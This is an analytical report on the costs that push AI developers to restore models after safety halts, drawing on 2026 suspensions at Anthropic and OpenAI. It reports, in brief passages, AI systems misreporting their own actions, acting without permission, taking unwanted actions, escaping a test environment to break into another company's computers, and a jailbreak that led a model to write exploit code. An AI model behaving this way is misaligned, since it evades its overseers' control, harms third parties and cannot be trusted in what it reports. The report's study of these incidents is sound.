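# Economic pressures on AI developers to resume deployment after a safety incident

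## Incidents, halts and returns to service

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide on 1 July.

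A developer that suspends a system after a safety incident loses revenue, customers and time. These losses grow the longer the suspension lasts, which puts pressure on the developer to resume. But finding out what went wrong and whether the repair works also takes time, and no measurement shows when that work is complete. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suspended products, releases and training runs on several occasions. How strong this pressure is, and how far a developer should yield to it, then became practical questions.

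In this report, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone misusing it, causes harm or shows that the system's safeguards can fail. A halt is any full or partial suspension of a system's use, release or training for safety reasons. The safety review is the work done between the halt and the restart to find the cause, fix it, test the fix and have somebody check it. A return to service is the full or limited restoration of the halted system. A staged return restores the system in steps, with fewer users, fewer functions or closer monitoring at first.

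This definition of an incident includes near misses, and people disagree about what counts as one. The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government treated this as a matter of national security. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially end new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view, but there was no agreed scale to test it against. The company has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds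 of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can obtain the technique.

### Selling and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer trains it and runs it in data centres. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet without holding the model itself, so the developer can restrict it or switch it off after the sale. A developer that publishes its model for download gives up that power.

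Individuals and offices mostly pay a flat subscription fee with a cap on usage. Companies that build the model into their own software usually pay per token (a fragment of text about as long as a short word), both for what they send and for what the model writes back. Cloud companies also resell access to their own customers. Fable 5 came back through all of these channels, but on different days and terms. Anthropic restored it first on its own products, where most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week. After that, Anthropic charged for usage credits. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow as soon as possible.

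A halt cuts some kinds of revenue sooner than others. Per-token revenue from a model ends when the model goes offline. Subscribers have already paid for the month, and many will stay if a fallback model (an older or weaker one that serves customers during the halt) does most of what they need. Customers of a cloud company can switch to another developer's model more easily, because the company's catalogue often includes rival models.

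Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests to a model and its answers, and block those that look dangerous. They sometimes block harmless content and sometimes miss harmful content, so the developer has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Anthropic describes a deliberate safety margin, in which its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin annoys more paying users, but it can also let a developer restore a model that it would otherwise have to keep offline.

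Incidents can happen during training, before a model has any customers. After the model learns to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of these tasks involve running code or using online tools, so a partly trained model with weak containment can reach computers it should not access.

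### The kinds of halt

Halts differ in how much of a developer's work they stop. From the mildest to the most severe:

- Blocking some requests. To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own count, stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Requests that it blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless coding work more often than before.

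- Limiting who has access. Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI was more selective with its Astra model: in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) it planned a wide release but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers to begin with.

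- Rolling back to an earlier version. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagined a developer with evidence that someone had used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep their access, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has closed the gap.

- Withdrawing a model. The suspension of Fable 5 is the plainest example.

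- Withholding a planned release. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

- Stopping internal use. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) the company described cutting off its own staff from a model built for long tasks, after the model had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests had not anticipated.

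- Stopping training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A further pause, in September, ended on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

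A system that returns to service often moves up this list but stays on it. Fable 5 was withdrawn, then returned with more requests blocked than before. OpenAI's long-task model returned to limited use with a new monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, retrained the model and replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards in place. It judged that the bad actions that still got through were of low severity. That review covered the cause, the fix and testing, but OpenAI mentions no outside check in its account. Fable 5 did have an outside check, by researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the public knows of their favourable verdict from Anthropic's own post.

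### The 2023 toolbox and its disincentives

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, wrote before any of these events. They borrowed from cybersecurity incident response and sorted the available measures into five groups. A developer can restrict particular users, cap how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market, through cutting the power to its servers, to destroying it. They also listed a moratorium, under which the model stays off until independent reviewers approve its return. For a model that had shown it could cause a catastrophe, they wanted "an extremely high bar" for redeployment, and in some cases no redeployment.

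Their list covers models already in customers' hands. It omits withheld releases and stopped training runs, which made up much of what happened in 2026. In the year's best-known incident, an OpenAI system escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. No public product was involved, so no measure aimed at customers would have contained it.

The paper's account of why a developer might hesitate to withdraw a model has aged better than the rest of it. O'Brien and colleagues identified three ways a withdrawal can harm the company. Its reputation suffers when applications that customers have built on the model stop working. It loses income during the outage, and more if customers move to a competitor, which becomes more likely the longer the model is down. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly reserve the right to withdraw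 the model.

Developers also face coordination problems. A cautious firm loses business to a careless rival, at least until the rival has a serious incident of its own. Openly downloadable models may soon match the ability that prompted the halt, in which case the halt improves safety less than it seemed to. Competition also gives firms a reason to play down risks before release, which leaves more problems to correct later. The evidence on this last point is mixed, since some companies have publicly described delaying products for safety tests.

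These arguments all rest on analogies with product recalls and cyber incidents, and the paper contains no measurements of losses. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on them. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many businesses had built into their work. This prediction, the paper's most specific, remains hard to check. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a poor test because the model had been on sale for only three days and its developer had no choice about withdrawing it.

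### Revenue now and revenue later

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day (the figure is invented). If the developer withdraws it for two weeks, it loses up to $140 million in revenue, less whatever customers spend on the fallback model, and the loss begins on the first day. If the developer instead pauses training of the model's successor for two weeks, current sales don't fall. The loss comes later, and its size depends on the successor's selling window, the months in which a new model earns most of its revenue before rivals or successors overtake it. If a competitor's release ends that window on a fixed date, launching two weeks late loses two weeks of sales, which at the same daily rate is again $140 million. If competitors have slowed down as well, the whole window shifts later, and the developer mainly loses the use of the money for two weeks. The developer therefore cannot know the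 cost of a training halt when it decides whether to halt, because that cost depends on what other companies do.

In either case, the developer must still pay its staff and meet its fixed compute commitments, which are contracts that charge for computing capacity whether or not the developer uses it.

The other kinds of halt fall between these two. Withholding a release shortens the time a developer has to sell a model it has already paid to train. Stopping internal use doesn't affect current sales, but it deprives the company's engineers of their best tool, which slows the next product. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's work on customer-facing products continued during the summer pause, yet OpenAI still wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave no dollar figure for either, but it estimated that its new monitoring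 takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work itself uses, an expense that continues after the halt ends.

Even the mildest interruptions cause losses, but these are hard to find in any accounts. A user whose harmless request is blocked may not mind, may try again or may take the work elsewhere without saying so.

### Chosen halts, ordered halts and ordinary outages

A developer that halts deployment voluntarily can decide when to resume, but one halted by government order may finish its repairs and still have to wait for officials to agree. On the available record, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time a leading AI company took a public model offline on US government instruction, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users those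 were and took the models offline for everyone, so the government only partly imposed the halt. Courts may become another source of orders. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards, The Korea Times reported.

A developer may halt work voluntarily without a safety incident. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

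In these cases, the halts that developers chose in 2026 affected training runs, internal tools, unreleased models and functions that the public did not yet have. The one model that a developer withdrew from paying customers was withdrawn under a government order. Developers may prefer halts whose costs come later. Another explanation is that the failures behind OpenAI's halts happened in testing, training and internal use, so that was where the company had something to stop. Both explanations probably apply, and I doubt anyone can separate them with so few cases.

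A safety halt differs from an ordinary outage in how the developer decides that service can resume. In an outage, a server or a piece of software has failed, the engineers want to restore it as soon as possible, and everyone can see when it works again. In a safety halt, the system usually still runs, but the developer has to establish that some harmful event will not happen, or will not happen often. It can only collect evidence until somebody decides that there is enough. A tired or worried company can settle for less evidence far more easily than it can claim that a failed server is working.

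Many business customers have contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime or a maximum repair time. If these clauses were written for server failures, a safety halt may count as a breach. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to include exceptions for extraordinary cases, so that a service guarantee does not give them a reason to put a dangerous model back online.

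## What a halt costs the developer

A halt costs a developer money because customers buy less, some want refunds or credits, computing capacity stands idle, staff have to find and repair the fault, and engineers who rely on the halted model work more slowly. Outsiders could do little more than guess at these sums until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. To do that in the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with its accounts and a list of its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. The company amended it on 2 November to add results up to the end of September.

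Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.29 billion, nearly all of it from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. These charges grow when the company's valuation rises and have little to do with running the business.

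According to Sacra, customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscribers brought in the other 21%. At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion.

### Lost sales

A simple formula gives the sales that a halt costs each day:

daily loss = daily revenue × share earned by the halted model × share of that revenue the fallback model does not keep

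Before the amendment, press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The amended figure raises every result below by about 1%. If the halted model earns 40% of revenue and the fallback model keeps 60% of that, the loss is $183 million × 0.4 × 0.4, or about $29 million a day. Both percentages are assumptions and do not come from the filing. Over the 18 full days that Fable 5 was off sale, the loss comes to $527 million. If the fallback model keeps 90%, the loss falls to about $7 million a day, or $132 million in total.

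| Share earned by halted model (assumed) | Share of that kept by fallback (assumed) | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $15 million | $264 million |
| 20% | 90% | $4 million | $66 million |
| 40% | 60% | $29 million | $527 million |
| 40% | 90% | $7 million | $132 million |
| 80% | 60% | $59 million | $1,054 million |
| 80% | 90% | $15 million | $264 million |

The assumed 40% has some support. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic sells several such models at once, so a 40% share would mean that one model earns about half of their combined revenue. This is plausible for a flagship but high for any other model.

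List prices provide a check on the share of revenue Anthropic keeps when customers switch to the fallback model. Sacra lists Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. A customer who moves from Fable to Opus for the same work therefore pays 40% as much. To keep 60% of the revenue from these customers, Anthropic would need them to use 50% more tokens, and to keep 90%, more than twice as many.

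Subscribers pay the same whichever model answers them, which raises the share of revenue the developer keeps. If the halted model's revenue splits between usage and subscriptions as the whole company's does, every customer accepts Opus, and nobody changes how much they use, the developer keeps about 53% of that revenue. The loss is then about $35 million a day, or $625 million over 18 days. At these prices, an estimate of 60% is slightly too high and 90% is far too high. But if the halted and fallback models are priced the same, as two successive versions of Opus might be, the developer loses revenue only from customers who leave or use less. Keeping 90% is then plausible, at least until customers start switching to rivals.

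A developer later recovers some of the sales it misses during a halt. A company with a large batch of documents to process, for example, may wait until service resumes. Some large customers have also agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They may have to make up any missed spending before that period ends, but most customers have no such obligation.

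When a developer loses a sale through a reseller, it also avoids the reseller's commission. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that Amazon's and Google's clouds handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If the same share of the halted model's sales went through those clouds, Anthropic would avoid about $40 million in fees on $527 million of lost sales.

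The actual suspension of Fable 5 probably cost much less than the one in the example, because the model was so new and the rest of the Claude range stayed available. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so even the assumed 40% and 60% would have meant a loss of only $366 million.

The quarter's results show no obvious loss from the suspension. Just after it began, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* cited a company projection of roughly $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating income for the quarter. Anthropic exceeded both figures. This is weak evidence that the halt was cheap, because revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, and growth that fast would hide a difference of a few hundred million dollars in either direction. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could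 hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such orders can do "significant reputational harm", but gave no figure for the sales lost in June.

### Refunds and repairs

Refunds should be counted within the formula, because they are revenue that the developer failed to retain by offering the fallback model. Listing them separately would count them twice. Refunding 18 days would cost $12 on a $20 monthly plan and $120 on Anthropic's $200 plan. All subscriptions together bring in about $25 million a day, so refunding every subscriber in full for 18 days would cost about $455 million. A developer that still offers a decent fallback model has little reason to do this. Credits towards future use cost less than their face value, because the developer loses only the cost of the computing needed to honour them and the revenue from anything the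 customer would have bought anyway.

The staff time for a repair also costs much less than the lost sales. Two hundred people, at an assumed $1 million each per year, cost about $10 million over 18 days.

The ongoing costs of a fix can exceed the cost of making it. OpenAI's new monitoring is one such expense, and the harmless requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocks are another. If such a classifier reduced the restored model's revenue by 2%, the developer would lose $1.5 million a day, given the assumed 40% share. Over six months, the loss would total about $265 million, half of what the 18-day halt cost in the example.

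A developer that responds to an incident by removing rule-breaking customers sooner may lose more revenue from that than from the halt. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is three to four times the loss in the example.

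### Which contracts each total counts

Reports of what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing range from about $417 billion to about $900 billion because they count different contracts on different dates.

Reuters found in a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025. By early 2026, its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion, for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. Yeni Şafak treats the $417 billion as the minimum Anthropic has agreed to pay since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and adds that cancellable and planned contracts would nearly double it.

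Anthropic has about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported on the blog thezvi. It owes $252 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". In the public filing, the minimum payments to these three companies had risen to about $269 billion. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the total with six partners at more than $500 billion.

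Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report a New York Times tally of Anthropic's supplier agreements, worth up to $807 billion. That total includes agreements that Anthropic may cancel and others whose final cost depends on how much capacity the supplier delivers. The largest cancellable item is a set of contracts with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end these contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027.

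The amended filing has the highest total, $895.4 billion. According to Sacra, that total includes short-term commitments, leases that have not yet begun and contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. Some of the payments run to 2045.

For a halt of a few weeks, these totals matter less than the payments due during it. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, or about $191 million a day if the payments fall evenly. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In May the price was $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic can cancel even these contracts only with 90 days' notice,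 so it could not avoid the payments during an 18-day halt.

### Whether fixed commitments make a halt dearer

Anthropic owes the $191 million a day whether or not it halts anything, so that money is not a cost of halting. Economists call this a sunk cost, which should not affect a decision because the decision can no longer change it.

Leaving all other expenses aside, a company that earns $183 million a day and owes $191 million a day in fixed payments is $8 million short each day. During the halt in the example, it earns $154 million a day, still owes $191 million, and is $37 million short. The halt therefore costs it $29 million a day, which is the amount of lost sales. Adding 18 days of fixed payments to the lost sales would put the cost of the halt at almost $4 billion, more than seven times the correct figure.

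The halt may even free useful chips, which can run the fallback model, train a successor, or carry out the tests that the safety review needs. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company named these purchases as a primary cause of its operating loss. A developer in that position can use the freed chips and buy less computing at the highest prices.

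The developer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, gives a rough range for the loss. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter. The range assumes that the other 56% all goes to computing. If sales fall by $527 million and all the freed chips stand idle, the developer loses the full amount. If each freed chip replaces one that the developer would otherwise have rented at the same price, the loss falls to about $232 million. The actual loss depends on how quickly engineers can move other work onto the freed chips and on which work the halt covers. If training stops too, as it did at OpenAI, there may be little permitted work left for the chips.

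Fixed payments affect how long a developer can sustain a halt. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that usage-based revenue combined with fixed infrastructure costs could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. For Anthropic, this danger looks remote in a halt of a few weeks, since the $527 million computing bill is 0.4% of its cash and short-term investments. Borrowing that sum for a year at 8.5%, roughly the yield thezvi reports on the company's junior debt, would cost about $45 million. A developer with the same contracts but little cash might have to borrow on much worse terms or sell shares at a bad time. The halt would cause that extra financing cost, though not the computing bill, which is due either way.

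A badly timed halt can make financing more expensive for a rich company too. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* noted in June that it is hard to sell shares at a near-trillion-dollar valuation with a key product off the market. By the autumn, Anthropic's reported valuation was about $1.5 trillion. If a halt made investors lower that by 0.1%, existing shareholders would lose $1.5 billion on paper, nearly three times the lost sales in the example.

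The sunk-cost argument is also limited to contracts that a developer has already signed. Anthropic needs its annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Sacra's figures show $447.5 billion falling due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. A halt that permanently slows the company's growth is therefore a far greater threat than one that costs 18 days of sales. A developer that expects to halt its models occasionally has good reason to sign smaller contracts or pay more for the right to cancel them.

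### The selling window

On 26 June or shortly before, while Fable 5 was still offline, the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball argued that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competition appears and margins shrink. He wrote that every "week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for doing so (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The training bill in this argument is already a sunk cost when a halt begins, so a delay can take away only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. As with any training pause, the loss depends on whether rivals will catch up on a fixed date, regardless of when the developer deploys.

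The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. These estimates assume a 30-day delay and a new model that brings in $29 million a day more than the one it replaces. If that extra revenue ends on a fixed date, the delay costs Anthropic about $880 million. If it instead lasts six months whenever it starts, Anthropic receives the same $5.3 billion a month later, which costs about $38 million at 8.5% a year. Ball's argument is right about the delay in the first case but overstates its cost by a factor of more than 20 in the second.

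A good deal of evidence suggests that a developer has limited time to profit from a new model before rivals catch up. Yeni Şafak reports that no leading developer of paid models has stayed ahead for long, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Sacra also describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better.

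The figure of 80% of revenue from models under six months old is consistent with Ball's account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it shows only that customers move quickly to new models. They may be moving from one Claude model to the next, in which case Anthropic itself closes each window by releasing a successor, and it can choose to delay that release. Rivals can also slow down. Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training or releases in the summer and autumn of 2026, so for part of the year neither faced a competitor moving at full speed.

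If rivals do not slow down, Ball's figure may be too low. A developer that trains one model late may also start the next one late. For several generations, it would then be a month behind where it could have been, and would lose some revenue in each. It could catch up by skipping a version or training the next model faster, but either would put pressure on its safety testing.

For a model already on sale, Ball's loss and the daily-loss formula measure the same money, so adding them together would count it twice. The formula treats each day off sale as permanently lost. It overstates the loss if the model stays competitive for longer because rivals are late, since the developer then recovers some of those days at the end.

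Ball also wrote that investors are building data centres for a global market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve the hundred or so companies that the US government might approve. This is hard to dispute as a claim about long-term investment, but it is too pessimistic about a short, limited return to service, because AI revenue is concentrated in a few large customers. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A developer that restored a model to its hundred largest customers could recover more than a quarter of the model's sales, provided that those customers use it about as much as they use the developer's other models.

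### When the developer's own engineers lose the model

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. The June order explicitly covered Anthropic's employees from other countries, so it affected the company's own staff as well as its customers.

When Anthropic's engineers lose its newest model, they can fall back on an older one, and in June every older Claude model was still available to them. The share of code that a model writes is also a poor measure of how much time it saves, since people still choose the tasks, review the results and wait for experiments to finish. Losing the newest model therefore does not imply that Anthropic does 90% less work. The cost depends on how much less research and engineering the company completes each day. No public figure for this exists, so the following numbers are assumptions.

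Suppose work slows by 10% during an 18-day halt. The company's next model then comes out 1.8 days late. If rivals keep to their schedules, that delay costs about $53 million, at $29 million a day. If work slows by half, the delay is nine days and the cost is about $264 million. If rivals slow down too, nearly all of this cost disappears.

In these examples, lost sales are much larger than the loss of internal use. The loss of internal use is larger when a developer halts a model it has never sold, such as the long-task model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff.

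Halting internal use can also make the halt longer, because engineers may need the model to help repair it. They may use it to write tests, search logs or produce examples for a new classifier. If they work 10% more slowly without it, a safety review that would have taken 18 days takes 20, and in the example the two extra days cost another $59 million in sales. A developer can avoid part of this by giving the repair team access to the model in an isolated environment, unless the incident has raised doubts about the isolation itself.

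## What customers lose in service, continuity and skill

In the formula for lost sales, the fallback model keeps a constant share of revenue. But by the eighteenth day of a halt, some customers have adapted and barely notice the missing model, while others have found another supplier.

### From the first error to a new supplier

The immediate effects of a suspension depend on how a customer uses the model. If an online shop's support chat sends every question to the model, the chat fails as soon as requests return errors, unless the shop's engineers have programmed it to try another model. A programmer who uses the model to write code loses help with new work, but finished programs keep running.

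Over the next few hours, people switch to the fallback model by hand, do the work themselves or put it off. Those who switch find that the fallback behaves differently. Their engineers have adjusted their prompts (the instructions their software sends with each request) by trial and error until the original model handled them well. Another model may skip part of an instruction, refuse a request that the first one accepted, or return a table in a form that the software can't read. The engineers rerun a set of old requests, compare the answers with ones they know to be good, rewrite the prompts and try again. This might take an afternoon for a simple internal tool, but it can take weeks for a system that works through many steps on its own, because a small early error can affect every later step.

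A customer that moves to another developer's model has to do the same retesting. It may also need a new contract, a security review and an agreement on where the supplier stores its data. This move, called switching here, can be temporary or lasting.

Customers have some practice coping with interruptions. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), lists 303 disruptions to Anthropic's services for developers between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting one to 24 hours. They averaged under three hours and totalled 838. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Fable 5 was off sale for 18 full days in a row, or 432 hours, about half of Anthropic's total for those 22 months. Code that keeps retrying a failed request for half a day would outlast most of the disruptions in the registry, but not an 18-day halt.

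Customers have to test their software again when the model returns. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned business customers that, because of Fable 5's stricter classifier, software that had worked well with the model in June could get answers from Opus 4.8 to the same requests in July. Some business accounts also had to turn on paid usage credits before they could use Fable 5.

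### When it pays a customer to leave

Suppose a customer loses $5,000 a day by using the fallback model and could end that loss by switching to a rival's model, which would cost $60,000 in testing and staff time. (These figures are invented.) If the customer knew the halt would last 18 days, it would switch on the first day, because waiting would cost $90,000, but if it knew the halt would last ten days, it would wait.

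Customers rarely know how long a halt will last. A cautious rule is to move once the losses from waiting equal the cost of moving, which takes 12 days here. If the halt ends sooner, the customer has lost as little as possible. If it continues, the customer's total cost is $120,000, twice the cost of moving immediately. No other fixed waiting time guarantees a lower ratio between what the customer spends and the least it could have spent. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

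| What the customer must do to move | Cost of moving (assumed) | Day on which it moves under the rule | Cost of an 18-day halt under the rule | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a second model it has already tested | $5,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Retest its prompts and software | $60,000 | 12 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Retest, sign a new contract and pass a security review | $300,000 | 60 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

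If customers behave roughly like this, those with a second model ready leave almost at once, and a large group may follow in the second or third week. The fallback model therefore keeps a smaller share of revenue the longer the halt lasts. A credible restart date would persuade some customers to wait, but a developer in the middle of a safety review often can't give one.

Moving back costs money too. If it costs $20,000 and the restored model is worth $200 a day more to the customer than the rival's, the customer needs 100 days to recover the expense. Developers release new models so often that a newer one may well arrive before then. A customer that meant to leave for two weeks can therefore end up staying away because it would not recover the cost of returning.

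Customers can make switching easier by sending their requests through a routing layer, software that gives several developers' models one common interface and can redirect a request in a fraction of a second. Buying through a cloud company's catalogue also helps, because the contract and much of the security approval may already cover rival models. Customers still need to test the new model either way, because its answers may be wrong for their purpose. Switching is hardest for companies that have adapted a whole product to one model's behaviour, and for banks, hospitals and public bodies that need formal approval for each new supplier.

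After the Fable 5 suspension, McCann quoted a company founder who advised customers to provide for a second model in their contracts. The law firm Steptoe gave legal practices similar advice. It added that, because the suspension order applied to foreign nationals, an international firm might one day have to decide by citizenship which of its lawyers may use a tool.

A second supplier gives less protection if the incident exposes a problem that rival models share, as Anthropic said the Fable 5 incident did. If the government had also applied its standard to those models, many customers would have lost their main and backup suppliers at the same time.

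There is little public evidence on how many companies keep a second supplier or return after a halt. Sacra describes companies that shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic, but its description doesn't show how common this is. Anthropic grew rapidly in the quarter after Fable 5 returned, which makes a mass departure of customers unlikely but could easily hide a smaller loss.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

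Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access late that month after responding to those concerns. The block was sudden and covered only Italy, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe who still had access. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and log their changes.

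*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate of how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. It used data on more than 8,000 GitHub users and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and the 50% figure covers only users who listed an employer or another organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't fall measurably.

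Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant change in overall output, but the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days of the ban, and the effect then shrank. One explanation that Kreitmeir and Raschky offer is that ChatGPT in 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners struggled to detect and correct.

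*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) looked at a longer period and reached a different result. It compared Italy with France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. It measured the productivity of 88,022 users by combining new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes to shared projects. Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2%, while more experienced users saw no significant change.

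The two teams disagree about whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues point out that four days is a short time in software development, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own weekly estimates show the largest overall drop, about 8%, in the first week. The teams also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week, so someone who worked on more days but finished less could count as a gain in the first study and a loss in the second.

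Italy's ChatGPT ban does not clearly show whether the damage from a halt of several weeks grows with time. Compared with the last week before the ban, productivity was down by about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Only the first and fourth drops are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fourth only weakly. Bonabi and colleagues say that the newest users did not fully recover within four weeks of ChatGPT's return, but they also report that no group differed significantly from its pre-ban level by then. A lasting loss is therefore possible but unproven.

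Some Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and in the use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. They write that Italians could still legally use Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but Bonabi and colleagues write that both launched in Europe after the ban, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. The second account is more specific and more convincing. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed lines of code, stayed available throughout the ban.

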